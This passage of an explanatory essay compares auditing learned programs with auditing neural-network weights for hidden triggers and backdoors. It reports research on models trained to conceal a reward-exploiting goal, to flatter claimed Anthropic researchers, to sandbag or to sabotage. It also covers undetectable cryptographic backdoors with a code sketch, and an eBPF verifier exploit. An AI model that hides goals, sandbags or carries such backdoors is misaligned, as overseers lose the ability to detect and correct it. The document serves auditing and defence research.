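Meyer and Ritchie also show how to calculate a limit on a program's running time from its length and how deeply its loops are nested. With one level of loops, the limit is a fixed multiple of the largest input. With two, it can grow exponentially. With three, it can involve an exponential tower of twos as high as the input, which for an input of 5 is a number with 19,729 digits. They concede that for deeply nested loops such a limit is probably no more useful in practice than having no limit.

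If a program always stops, every test an auditor runs gives an answer, but a machine still may not be able to find a trigger. Consider a bounded-loop program that reads a number n, runs another program P for n steps, and approves the application if P has finished by then. This program always stops, but it approves some application exactly when P eventually halts, so deciding whether it ever approves anyone would again solve the halting problem.

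Comparing a delivered program with a trusted one runs into the same difficulty. *The Equivalence Problem of Simple Programs* (1970) reports that no method can determine whether two programs always give the same results once they have loops inside loops, though a method exists for programs without nested loops.

### Formulas with and without sine

In 1968, Daniel Richardson showed that formulas have these problems too if the language includes sine, even though they have no loops. Poonen explains a later version of the result, which uses the fact that sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number. A formula can therefore single out the whole numbers, and no method can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers.

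The simplest case has one variable:

```
−2 + 4 × (x² − 9)² + G × sin²(πx)
```

Here G is a large number. The sine term makes the result large unless x is close to a whole number, and the middle term does the same unless x² is close to 9. At x = 3 both terms vanish and the result is −2. If 8 replaces 9, no whole number solves the equation, and even at x = 3 the result is 2. So the formula goes below zero for some x exactly when the equation has a whole-number solution. This is easy to check for x² = 9, but no method can check it for all equations with many variables.

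Formulas with a single variable can be just as hard. *The removal of π from some undecidable problems involving elementary functions* (Laczkovich, 2003) proves this for formulas that combine whole numbers, x, sines of powers of x, and sines that contain another sine. *Elementary functions*, also by Laczkovich, considers the same formulas with cosines of powers of x in place of the nested sines. A machine can decide whether one of these formulas equals zero somewhere in a given interval, provided an unproved conjecture in number theory is true.

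Richardson's theorem is a smaller obstacle to auditing a loan formula than it first appears, because its argument relies on infinitely many whole numbers and the formula has to work only for realistic incomes and debts. If a continuous formula stays clearly below a limit over those ranges, an interval check can confirm this by dividing the ranges into small enough pieces. A narrow spike in the formula requires very small pieces, and the check may never finish if the formula exactly touches the limit.

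Without sine, a machine can decide any statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparisons, "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is". *A Decision Method for Elementary Algebra and Geometry* (Tarski, 1998, a reprint of work from 1948) gives a decision method for these statements, meaning one that always gives an answer in a finite number of steps. The method removes "for every" and "there is". For instance, "there is an x for which x² + bx + c = 0" becomes b² − 4c ≥ 0, which a machine can check for any b and c.

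This method can handle the loan rule, because `max` is a choice between two cases. It can also handle division and square roots, which can be rewritten as multiplication. Exponentials are harder, and Poonen says the known method for them relies on the same unproved conjecture.

The drawback of Tarski's method is the amount of computation it takes. MathWorld's reference list includes a 1988 paper titled "Real Quantifier Elimination Is Doubly Exponential". A doubly exponential quantity grows roughly like 2^(2^n), which is about 4 billion for n = 5 and has 309 digits for n = 10. The method also assumes exact arithmetic, so it would get Rump's expression right even though the lender's computer would still get it wrong.

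### Finite programs and sums of trees

A program without loops that reads a fixed number of bits has only finitely many possible inputs, so a machine can decide any property of its results. The check can account for the computer's own arithmetic, including rounding and NaN. Running the program on every input is the obvious method, but even a single 64-bit reference number makes it impractical.

An SMT solver can often avoid this by working with the conditions in the program. If an auditor uses it to look for an approved applicant with fewer than 30 points, the solver can take the 19-digit number directly from the line that compares it with the reference number. This works only if the condition is easy to reverse, and a supplier can use cryptography to make reversing it hard.

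An ordinary neural network of fixed size also belongs to this class, since it performs a fixed sequence of additions, multiplications and comparisons. Such networks are hard to check because of the amount of computation required, not because of Rice's theorem. A recurrent network that can run for any number of steps with exact arithmetic falls outside this class, and Poonen describes a proof that such a network can simulate any computer.

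A decision tree runs a series of tests on the inputs, such as whether the debt is over 20, and each sequence of results leads to a leaf that holds a decision. A tree ensemble adds up the results of many trees. It is often more accurate than a single tree on tabular data, but it can also hide a trigger that no single tree contains. Suppose one tree gives 20 points to anyone with a debt over 61.4, and another gives 20 points to anyone with a debt of 61.5 or less. Everyone gets 20 points except people with debts between those figures, who get 40. If approval requires 30 points, only they are approved.

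A set of 100 trees with eight leaves each has 8^100 combinations of leaves, or about 2 × 10^90. Many are contradictory, but searching the rest can be as hard as the satisfiability problem, which no known method solves quickly in all cases. That problem is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every condition in a list, such as "A or not B or C". Trees can encode it by using one small tree per condition, which adds a point if the condition is true. The total can then equal the number of trees only if some set of values satisfies every condition. Loop-free programs can encode the same problem.

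### Every leaf of a small tree

With a single tree, the auditor can list everything the model does. This tree approximates the loan rule, again with amounts in thousands of dollars:

```
debt ≤ 20?
├─ yes: income < 30?
│       ├─ yes: refuse                     (1)
│       └─ no:  approve                    (2)
└─ no:  income < 50?
        ├─ yes: debt ≤ 61.4?
        │       ├─ yes: refuse             (3)
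        │       └─ no:  debt ≤ 61.5?
        │               ├─ yes: approve    (4)
        │               └─ no:  refuse     (5)
        └─ no:  debt ≤ 30?
                ├─ yes: approve            (6)
                └─ no:  refuse             (7)
```

To find the applicants who reach a leaf, a machine follows the path down and combines the conditions along it:

| Leaf | Debt | Income | Decision |
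|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 or less | under 30 | refuse |
| 2 | 20 or less | 30 or more | approve |
| 3 | over 20, up to 61.4 | under 50 | refuse |
| 4 | over 61.4, up to 61.5 | under 50 | approve |
| 5 | over 61.5 | under 50 | refuse |
| 6 | over 20, up to 30 | 50 or more | approve |
| 7 | over 30 | 50 or more | refuse |

Every applicant with valid figures appears in exactly one row. To check that nobody with fewer than 30 points gets a loan, a machine needs to check only the applicant with the fewest points in each approving leaf. In leaf 2, this applicant has an income of 30 and a debt of 20, which give exactly 30 points. In leaf 6, an income of 50 and a debt of 30 also give 30 points. In leaf 4, even the best applicants have fewer than 50 − 2 × 41.4 = −32.8 points, so this leaf breaks the rule. The table shows exactly which applicants reach it.

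If incomes range up to 200 and debts up to 100, about one random test in 4,000 would land in leaf 4. A saboteur could defeat random tests by making leaf 4's region a million times smaller, but the table would still have seven rows. Even without a specification, a reader might question a thin strip of approvals between two large regions of refusals.

This clarity makes the tree less accurate. The real rule has a sloping boundary between approval and refusal, and a tree that tests one input at a time can only approximate a slope with steps. An applicant with an income of 100 and a debt of 31 has 78 points under the rule, enough for approval, but the tree classifies the application as a refusal. Adding leaves would make the steps smaller, but it would also make the table longer.

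### VIPER and the game of Pong

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) used single decision trees to control moving systems. Its method, VIPER, first trains a neural network and then trains a tree to imitate it. The tree learns from the network in repeated rounds, as the racing program did.

VIPER also weights each situation by the difference between the network's estimated values for its chosen action and the worst action, then picks training examples in proportion to these weights. The tree therefore uses few leaves for situations where the choice of action matters little. In the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, compared with 7,967 for the older method without the weights. The tree received the positions and movements of the ball and paddle as numbers, not the picture on the screen.

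For five situations in the game, Bastani and colleagues calculated how far the inputs could change before the tree chose a different move. They found the nearest point in every leaf with a different move, which took under three seconds per situation. For a neural network that played from the same inputs, a specialized tool called Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds on four of the situations, with much coarser precision, and gave no answer within an hour on the fifth. This comparison is out of date, because tools for networks have had years to improve.

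They couldn't prove that the tree never loses at the original Pong because they had no exact description of how the game works, so they built a simpler version in which a wall replaces the opponent. A tree with 31 nodes got a perfect score in tests. They then used an SMT solver to search for a way the tree could lose, checking whether a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen always comes back up within 40 steps.

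The solver found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The tests had not revealed this behavior. Bastani and colleagues found the faulty region in the tree and added one question at the top to choose a safer move there. Making the paddle slightly longer also fixed the problem. After either repair, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. The original network did not fail on this counterexample, but the researchers had no way of knowing whether it failed on others.

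The other proofs are weaker. In the cart-pole task, a controller pushes a cart to keep a pole upright. A tree with three nodes got a perfect score, and the solver proved that it keeps the pole up, but only for the first ten steps and under simplified physics.

Trees grow quickly as tasks get harder, so a tree that is easy for a machine to check can still be too large for anyone to read. VIPER's tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. The VIPER paper reports no proof about this tree. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees are larger than their performance requires. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a person can always look up the conditions behind one action but can't work through a deep tree by hand.

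### Which contest tricks survive

Restricting the language removes some of the four classes of contest tricks and leaves others:

| Trick | C program | Formula | Single decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the language | yes | only through unusual operators | no |
| Representation of numbers | yes | yes | only through invalid inputs |
| Dependence on the environment | yes | only through the inputs | only through the inputs |
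| Wrong logic | yes | yes | yes |

When a language is restricted, tricks that rely on its quirks are mostly the first to become impossible. Åkesson's warhead detector needs two files that disagree about a type, and a formula has neither files nor types. Even a safer general-purpose language helps. Wheeler cites a programmer who argued that Java prevents many of the C tricks, though the same programmer also described ways to write underhanded Java. In a JavaScript contest, many entrants hid the malicious part in a block of encoded text that looked like a key, which would do nothing in a language that can't run text as code. Others added a comment linking to a programming forum so that reviewers would take the strange code for a known solution, but this wouldn't affect a mechanical checker, which ignores comments.

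Numerical tricks are harder to eliminate, because a formula still adds and multiplies, and so still rounds. A tree only compares each input with a constant, so it rounds almost nothing. But a NaN input can still exploit the tree above. If the debt is 10 and the income is NaN, the test "income < 30" is false, so the applicant reaches leaf 2, which approves the loan.

The Election Day trick works on a formula or a tree only if the date is an input, and an auditor can check that by reading the list of inputs.

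No language prevents wrong logic. Leaf 4 is a valid part of a valid tree. It is wrong only because it conflicts with what a lender wants, and a checker can't detect that unless someone writes down the lender's requirements.

### The specification problem

John Meacham's redaction program shows how easily a specification can omit an important requirement. If an auditor requires that every pixel in the chosen area display as black, the program complies, and a machine could prove it. But the output file still leaks information about the original pixels. To rule out the leak, someone has to think of a different requirement, that two images that differ only inside the chosen area must produce identical files.

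The loan rule has a similar gap. A program that refuses everyone satisfies "nobody with fewer than 30 points gets a loan", and so does one that applies the 30-point cutoff but also refuses anyone with a particular surname. Adding "everybody with at least 30 points gets one" closes the gap, but the two requirements together are a complete loan rule, which the lender could run instead. A specification that rules out all hidden behavior has to fix every decision, and people train models because they can't write such a specification.

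A perfect score doesn't prove that a tree is stable, meaning that it settles the cart and pole at their target. In a second version of the cart-pole task, the tree again scored perfectly, but Bastani and colleagues found that neither it nor the original network was stable. The score required only that the pole not fall too far. To get a tree that they could prove stable, they had to train a new one on a different controller, and the proof held only for starting points very close to the target.

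Partial specifications can still exclude whole families of triggers. "Changing only the reference number never changes the decision" excludes every trigger that depends on that number. "A higher income never turns an approval into a refusal" excludes a trigger that approves someone at $43,217 who would be refused at $43,300. An auditor can write both without knowing the right decision for anyone. Neither would exclude the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, because the people who wrote the specification might believe it too.

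### When the checker is wrong

The Linux kernel has one of the most widely used program checkers. Users can load small programs written in a restricted language called eBPF into the kernel, for example to filter network traffic. Because a faulty program there could take over the computer, a verifier first checks that each program will finish and will access only permitted memory. The verifier rejected all loops until 2019, when it began accepting loops that it can follow to the end. It tracks the range of values that each variable can have, much as interval arithmetic does, and rejects programs that it can't follow.

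In 2017, Jann Horn, a security researcher at Google, reported a mistake in how the verifier extended a 32-bit number to 64 bits (CVE-2017-16995). If all 32 bits were ones, the verifier treated the result as −1. When the kernel ran the program, it filled the upper 32 bits with zeros and got 4,294,967,295. An attacker could write a program that compared this number with −1. The verifier treated the two as always equal, so it never checked the code for the unequal case. When the program ran, they were unequal, and the kernel ran the unchecked code, which could give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

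This is the same kind of trick used in the contest, but it is meant to fool a machine instead of a person. As in Åkesson's detector, two pieces of software interpret the same bits differently.

Similar bugs followed. In 2020, the researcher Manfred Paul took over a computer at a hacking competition through another error in how the verifier tracked 32-bit values (CVE-2020-8835). The verifier also calculated wrong ranges after some operations on individual bits (CVE-2021-3490), and it skipped dangerous paths because it wrongly treated them as already checked (CVE-2023-2163). Although the verifier is meant to make eBPF programs safe, several Linux distributions now block ordinary users by default from loading them.

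The eBPF verifier is hard to get right because eBPF has memory, many operations and two sizes of number, and the verifier's code runs to well over 10,000 lines. A program that lists the leaves of a decision tree fits on a page, so an auditor can have two people write it independently and compare the lists their programs produce.

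## Are programs easier to audit than weights of equal ability?

A decision tree with seven leaves is easy to check both because it is a tree and because it is small. A neural network with nine weights is also easy to read. A fair comparison therefore needs a program and a network that do the same job about equally well, and two essays argue that the program would then lose most or all of its advantage in auditability.

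### What the labels contribute

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, makes one of these arguments in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. His example is a small causal model in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of them can wet the sidewalk, and a wet sidewalk is slippery.

The model looks clear because of its labels, but they don't affect its calculations. With different labels, it could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, which affect sleep, which affects work the next day. With random strings as labels, it would compute the same results but look much less interpretable. Wentworth takes interpreting a model to mean working out what its parts correspond to in the world. He argues that checking whether a variable named "tree" really tracks trees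 is no easier than checking what a neuron tracks. He suggests that networks' lack of labels is lucky, because labels could give people a false sense of understanding.

Many entrants in the underhanded-code contests used misleading names, which supports him on one point. His argument is strongest for models with hidden variables, whose meaning depends on what the model learned, and weaker for the loan program, where an auditor can trace the value of `income` to the income field on the form. The program defines `excess` as `max(0, debt - 20)`, so if a saboteur renamed it `savings`, an auditor could see from the same line that the name is wrong. A machine can also list the leaves of a decision tree, or prove that a higher income never hurts an applicant, without relying on the names, as long as the inputs are correctly identified.

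Several commenters on Wentworth's essay argue that structure matters even without labels. If a system runs a known inference procedure on a large probabilistic model, an auditor already knows what kind of calculation it performs. Discovering the same procedure inside a neural network would be major progress. The counterargument in the thread is that the probabilistic model itself is a circuit much like a neural network.

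According to another reply, the essay compares the wrong things. People find Pearl's models clear because a person chose each variable and connection, whereas training sets a network's weights. A probabilistic model with a billion learned variables would be a black box too, because nobody would have time to label them. By this argument, learned programs should be easier to read than networks only if the search keeps them small or builds them from parts that people already understand.

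### Does the difficulty come from the domain?

The second essay, 1a3orn's *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, argues that large language models are hard to interpret mostly because of what they learn. Text can be about anything, so a model that predicts it well has to represent a great deal about the world, and those representations will be complicated in any form. 1a3orn expects any model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 to be very hard to interpret at first.

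1a3orn also suspects that general intelligence requires huge numbers of simple connected units. Animal brains have them, and within a few years neural networks outperformed translation and image recognition systems that people had spent years building by hand. Of the systems of this kind that people know how to build, matrices may be the easiest to study, because researchers can copy them exactly and run them one step at a time. Researchers have already edited a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

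Critics replied that if people can interpret a network at all, it must contain an algorithm that someone could in principle have written directly. 1a3orn answered that even if a readable version exists, people may not be able to find it. For example, a common type of network can be converted exactly into a decision tree, but the tree may be enormous, and tree-learning methods might never find it.

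One critic gave chess as a counterexample. Programmers hand-wrote rules for evaluating positions, and these worked well until neural networks replaced them. The critic expects that hand-built systems would have kept improving, only more slowly. This is reasonable for chess, which has fixed rules and a clear winner, but it applies less to text, where nobody can list the relevant features.

Others argued for modular systems that pass only limited information between parts, for example by keeping knowledge of the world separate from goals. 1a3orn agreed that this would help but expected limits to how far designers can take it. A narrow connection between parts gives an auditor less to inspect. A small example is the SymTorch physics experiment, in which PySR recovered all four force laws only when the network had to pass on its results in two numbers.

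Some interpretability researchers object that a network's structure also makes it harder to audit. Networks often store several unrelated features in the same units, which is called superposition, so even a simple fact may have no single place where an auditor can look for it. If this objection is right, the domain sets a minimum difficulty, but a network can be much harder to read than that.

### The same task at different sizes

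One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's essay imagines a task that either a probabilistic program or a neural network could do, each using unlabeled numbers. If the program needs 5 numbers and the network needs 5,000, the program is obviously easier to interpret. If the program needs a trillion and the network needs a quadrillion, the program still has a thousandth as many, but nobody can read either.

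ARC's *AlgZoo* makes it possible to test the small end of this range. It is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. One group of networks reads a list of numbers and gives the position of the second-largest. A program for this task needs three lines:

```
def second_largest(numbers):
    order = sorted(range(len(numbers)), key=lambda i: numbers[i])
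    return order[-2]
```

It sorts the positions by the number at each one and returns the last but one. If no two numbers are equal, it is right for every list of two or more. ARC studied three networks closely:

| Length of list | Weights | Accuracy | Does ARC understand the network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | wrong about once in 13,000 | yes |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | no |

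The smallest network is quite readable. In a perfect version that ARC wrote by hand, one hidden unit computes how much the second number exceeds the first, the other computes the reverse, and the output compares them. The trained network does almost the same, but it weights the two numbers differently by about one part in 2,000, so it makes mistakes when they are nearly equal.

In the 432-weight network, ARC worked out what 5 of the 16 hidden units do. One of them roughly tracks the largest number so far, not counting the latest. Most of the other 11 have too many strong connections to separate. ARC's demanding standard for understanding a network is roughly that someone can calculate its accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as by testing it on random inputs. An auditor needs an even stricter standard, because random tests miss rare triggers.

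This result suggests that the difficulty does not come only from the domain. Finding the second-largest number is a very simple task, yet a team of specialists could not explain how a network with a few hundred weights does it. A person wrote the program above, but that does not make the comparison unfair to networks, because DreamCoder learned a routine for the nth largest number from examples.

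A program that matches even a small language model might be very long. Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model that Tan and colleagues used, has 1.5 billion weights, which take up about 3 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Nobody knows how short an equally capable program could be, but if it needed a tenth of the space, it would have about 7.5 million lines of 40 characters each. A reviewer who read 200 lines an hour for 2,000 hours a year would take almost 19 years to read it once. In the code-review experiments, people looking for security flaws missed many of them in 160 lines.

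A researcher who works on probabilistic programming argues that people already use large programs, such as the Unity game engine and Pixar's rendering software, that no individual fully understands but that are much easier to interpret than a neural network. That is true of these programs, but people designed them in parts and can explain what each part is for. The researcher concedes that program synthesis is only beginning to produce programs like this. A search that rewards only the score does not favor dividing millions of lines into parts that a person can check separately.

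### How readable are learned control programs?

Most learned programs are between three lines and millions of lines long. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) measures the readability of programs that control games and simulated robots. The study distilled trained networks into about 40,000 simpler policies, including decision trees, linear formulas and small networks.

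One of their examples drives a car out of a valley. The engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so the car has to swing back and forth. The program calculates three scores from the car's position, `s[0]`, and its velocity, `s[1]`:

```
y0 =  0.969 * s[0] - 30.830 * s[1] + 0.575     (push left)
y1 = -0.205 * s[0] + 22.592 * s[1] - 0.63      (coast)
y2 = -0.763 * s[0] +  8.237 * s[1] + 0.054     (push right)
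```

The program chooses the action with the highest score. When the car is stationary near the bottom of the valley, at position −0.5, the scores are 0.09, −0.53 and 0.44, so the program pushes right. If the car is moving left at 0.02, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so the program pushes left. Trying a few more values shows that the program mostly pushes the way the car is already moving, which is how someone gets a swing to go higher.

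These nine constants are also the weights of a one-layer network, so the program and the network are the same model written two ways. A person can read it because it is small and the simulator's documentation explains the two inputs.

Kohler and colleagues measured the programs instead of having people read them. They used the time a program takes to choose an action as a stand-in for the work of following one decision, and its size in bytes as a stand-in for the work of reading all of it. They first rewrote every policy as plain Python that does one operation at a time. Without this step, models of the same type scored almost the same however many numbers they contained, because optimized software hid the difference.

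In the experiments, no type of policy gave the best balance of readability and performance on every task. Small networks tended to perform best on simple control tasks, and trees on Atari games. More readable policies did not always perform worse and sometimes performed better. The imitations nearly always matched the original networks on the simple tasks, but on average they fell short on simulated robots and Atari games. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* reports more favorable results, with tree programs that match the original networks and that people can explain and edit.

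Time and size show how much an auditor has to read, but they are poor measures of whether the auditor would find anything, because an extra line for one special input adds only a few bytes and almost no time. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023) proposes a score based on GPT-4 and tests it on programs that the researchers obfuscated to different degrees without changing what they do. That is a sensible test for code that is openly hard to read, but underhanded code might well get an excellent score because it is written to be easy to read.

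### What audits of weights now find

Researchers test audits of language models with auditing games, in which one team trains a hidden behavior into a model and other teams try to find it. In a 2025 game by Anthropic, researchers trained a model to have the goal of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it, and to conceal that goal. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four human teams found it.

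Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a rerun of the game with AI auditors, since people can't replay it once they know the answer. The auditors could talk to the model, search its training data and use tools that examine its internal signals. A single auditor solved the game 13% of the time, and often failed because it held on to an early guess. Pooling the findings of many auditors raised the rate to 42%. Winning required the training-data search and the internal tools. Anthropic had developed the auditors on this game, though, so they might do worse on a new one.

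AuditBench is a broader test. Sheshadri and colleagues made four versions of a model for each of the 14 behaviors, combining two ways of teaching the behavior with two ways of training the model not to admit it. The auditor, a small 2025 model called Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses about each model. It found the behavior 35.5% of the time with conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second language model to write many varied openings for the target to continue.

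Tools that read or changed the network's internal signals were less useful. On models that had learned the behavior from documents and had the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by about four percentage points. One tool, meant to make the model more honest, caused models to report faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time investigating them.

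One of the behaviors has a real trigger. The model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. The auditor rarely found this through conversation. When it had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the auditor found the behavior in 29 of 32 runs on the models with weaker training against confession. This worked because training had left traces of the trigger in the model's writing. If the trigger were a random 64-bit number, getting the model to write it would probably be much harder.

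Sheshadri and colleagues report that in another auditing game, from 2025, auditors who could only query the models failed to identify those that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities. AuditBench also has no clean models, so it can't measure false alarms. Anthropic has designed a blind audit that can, with three models trained to sabotage work and two harmless ones. But the three models weren't trained to hide their sabotage, so even a perfect result would not show that auditors can find concealed behavior.

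These success rates can't be compared directly with those of the code reviewers, who looked for different faults in a few pages of code. Hiding the same behavior in a program and in a network of equal ability, then giving both to auditors, would settle the question, but none of these experiments did this.

### Backdoors that no audit of the weights can find

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some networks can be tampered with in ways that an audit of the weights can't detect. Their first method works on any model and adds a check for a digital signature in the input, a code that only someone with a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse), nobody without the key can feasibly find an input on which the altered model differs from the original, although someone who studies the weights may notice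 the check. The second method hides the tampering as well. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, where each unit takes the cosine of a random combination of the inputs, and only the output weights are trained. The supplier follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data but draws the "random" numbers from a special distribution. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient method can tell this network from an untampered one. A variant for another kind of one-layer network relies on a different hardness assumption. The proofs of complete undetectability don't cover deep networks in which training adjusts all the weights.

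Written out as a program, the first method is easy to see:

```
def approve(income, debt, note):
    if valid_signature(KEY, (income, debt), note): return True
    ...
```

`KEY` might be a 256-bit number, which has up to 78 digits. Neither an auditor nor an SMT solver can trigger this line, because that would require forging a signature. The auditor therefore can't follow the usual advice to confirm a suspicion with a failing input, but can still ask why a loan rule checks a signature.

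The second method would look like a very long formula:

score = w₁ × cos(2π(a₁ × income + b₁ × debt + c₁)) + w₂ × cos(…) + …

Written as a program, a network with 30 inputs and 500 terms has 16,000 constants. The unaltered and altered versions both look like lists of random numbers, and no efficient analysis can tell them apart. Writing the network as a program therefore exposes only the first of the two backdoors.

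### Refusing what nobody can explain

An auditor can still reject the cosine formula without knowing which version it is. Suppose a lender requires the supplier to give a purpose for every part and a source for every constant, such as a regulation or a fit that the auditor can repeat. The supplier can't do this for 16,000 random constants, so the lender refuses both versions and asks for a simpler rule.

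Under this requirement, the auditor no longer has to find a trigger, because the supplier has to justify everything that might contain one. An honest supplier can usually do this for a nine-node formula, but nobody can do it for the 432 weights in ARC's network, let alone for 1.5 billion. The requirement would therefore exclude every large neural network, including the harmless ones.

A lender could accept a weaker explanation for weights, that they came from a training run someone can check. To stop the second backdoor, the lender would have to supply the random numbers or make the supplier prove that they are genuine. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss this approach and warn that such proofs take considerably more computation than the training. They also say the approach suits suppliers who provide only computing power, and is much harder to apply if the supplier also provides the expertise.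 Even then, the lender would know where the weights came from but not what they do, so the check would not catch a rule that asthma lowers risk.

They also suggest adding random noise to the inputs and averaging the model's answers, which doesn't require detecting the backdoor. This can cancel a backdoor that relies on tiny changes to an application. But a supplier who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to need larger changes, and adding more noise makes ordinary decisions less accurate.

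The requirement to explain everything stops some of the attacks in earlier examples but not others:

| Hidden behavior | Does the requirement stop it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for a 19-digit reference number | yes | the number has no source |
| Signature check in a loan rule | yes | the check has no purpose |
| List of decisions stored in a 120-digit constant | yes | the data can't justify so many digits |
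| Lena Olson's 5,000,000 microseconds | only if someone checks the arithmetic | the constant has a plausible explanation, but it is ten times too large |
| Åkesson's warhead detector | no | every line has a purpose, and the fault is a missing line |
| Vacation price that can be negative | no | the formula lacks a check |
| Lower risk for patients with asthma | no | the hospital's data support it |

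Asking the supplier to explain the code works best for finding things that someone has added. It does little to reveal missing checks, and a saboteur who can write innocent-looking code can also write a explanation that hides the sabotage. Mechanical checks like Wheeler's and a restricted language can catch some of the remaining faults. Repeating a fit is also better than reading an account of it, because the supplier can't influence the result if the auditor controls the data and the software.

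The requirement also rules out useful programs. FunSearch's seven-line rule for packing bins subtracts the fourth power of the remaining gap, and it would be hard to explain why the fourth power is right and the third is not. A warehouse would probably accept an unexplained exponent if the rule used fewer bins, because a bad decision only wastes a bin, and someone can count the bins. A lender has more reason to refuse an unexplained term, because a wrongful approval may go unnoticed for years.

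How much performance a buyer gives up by choosing a program or simple model over a neural network depends on the task. Judging by the FICO loan data, a lender loses little or nothing by insisting on a simple model. In the racing game, the short program was clearly slower than the original network on both training tracks. For the simulated running robot, VIPER's tree nearly matched the network but needed thousands of nodes, and few suppliers could explain every threshold in a tree that size. No program of similar ability is available for reading scanned forms or answering questions in ordinary language, so a buyer must either accept weights that nobody can fully explain or go without the system.
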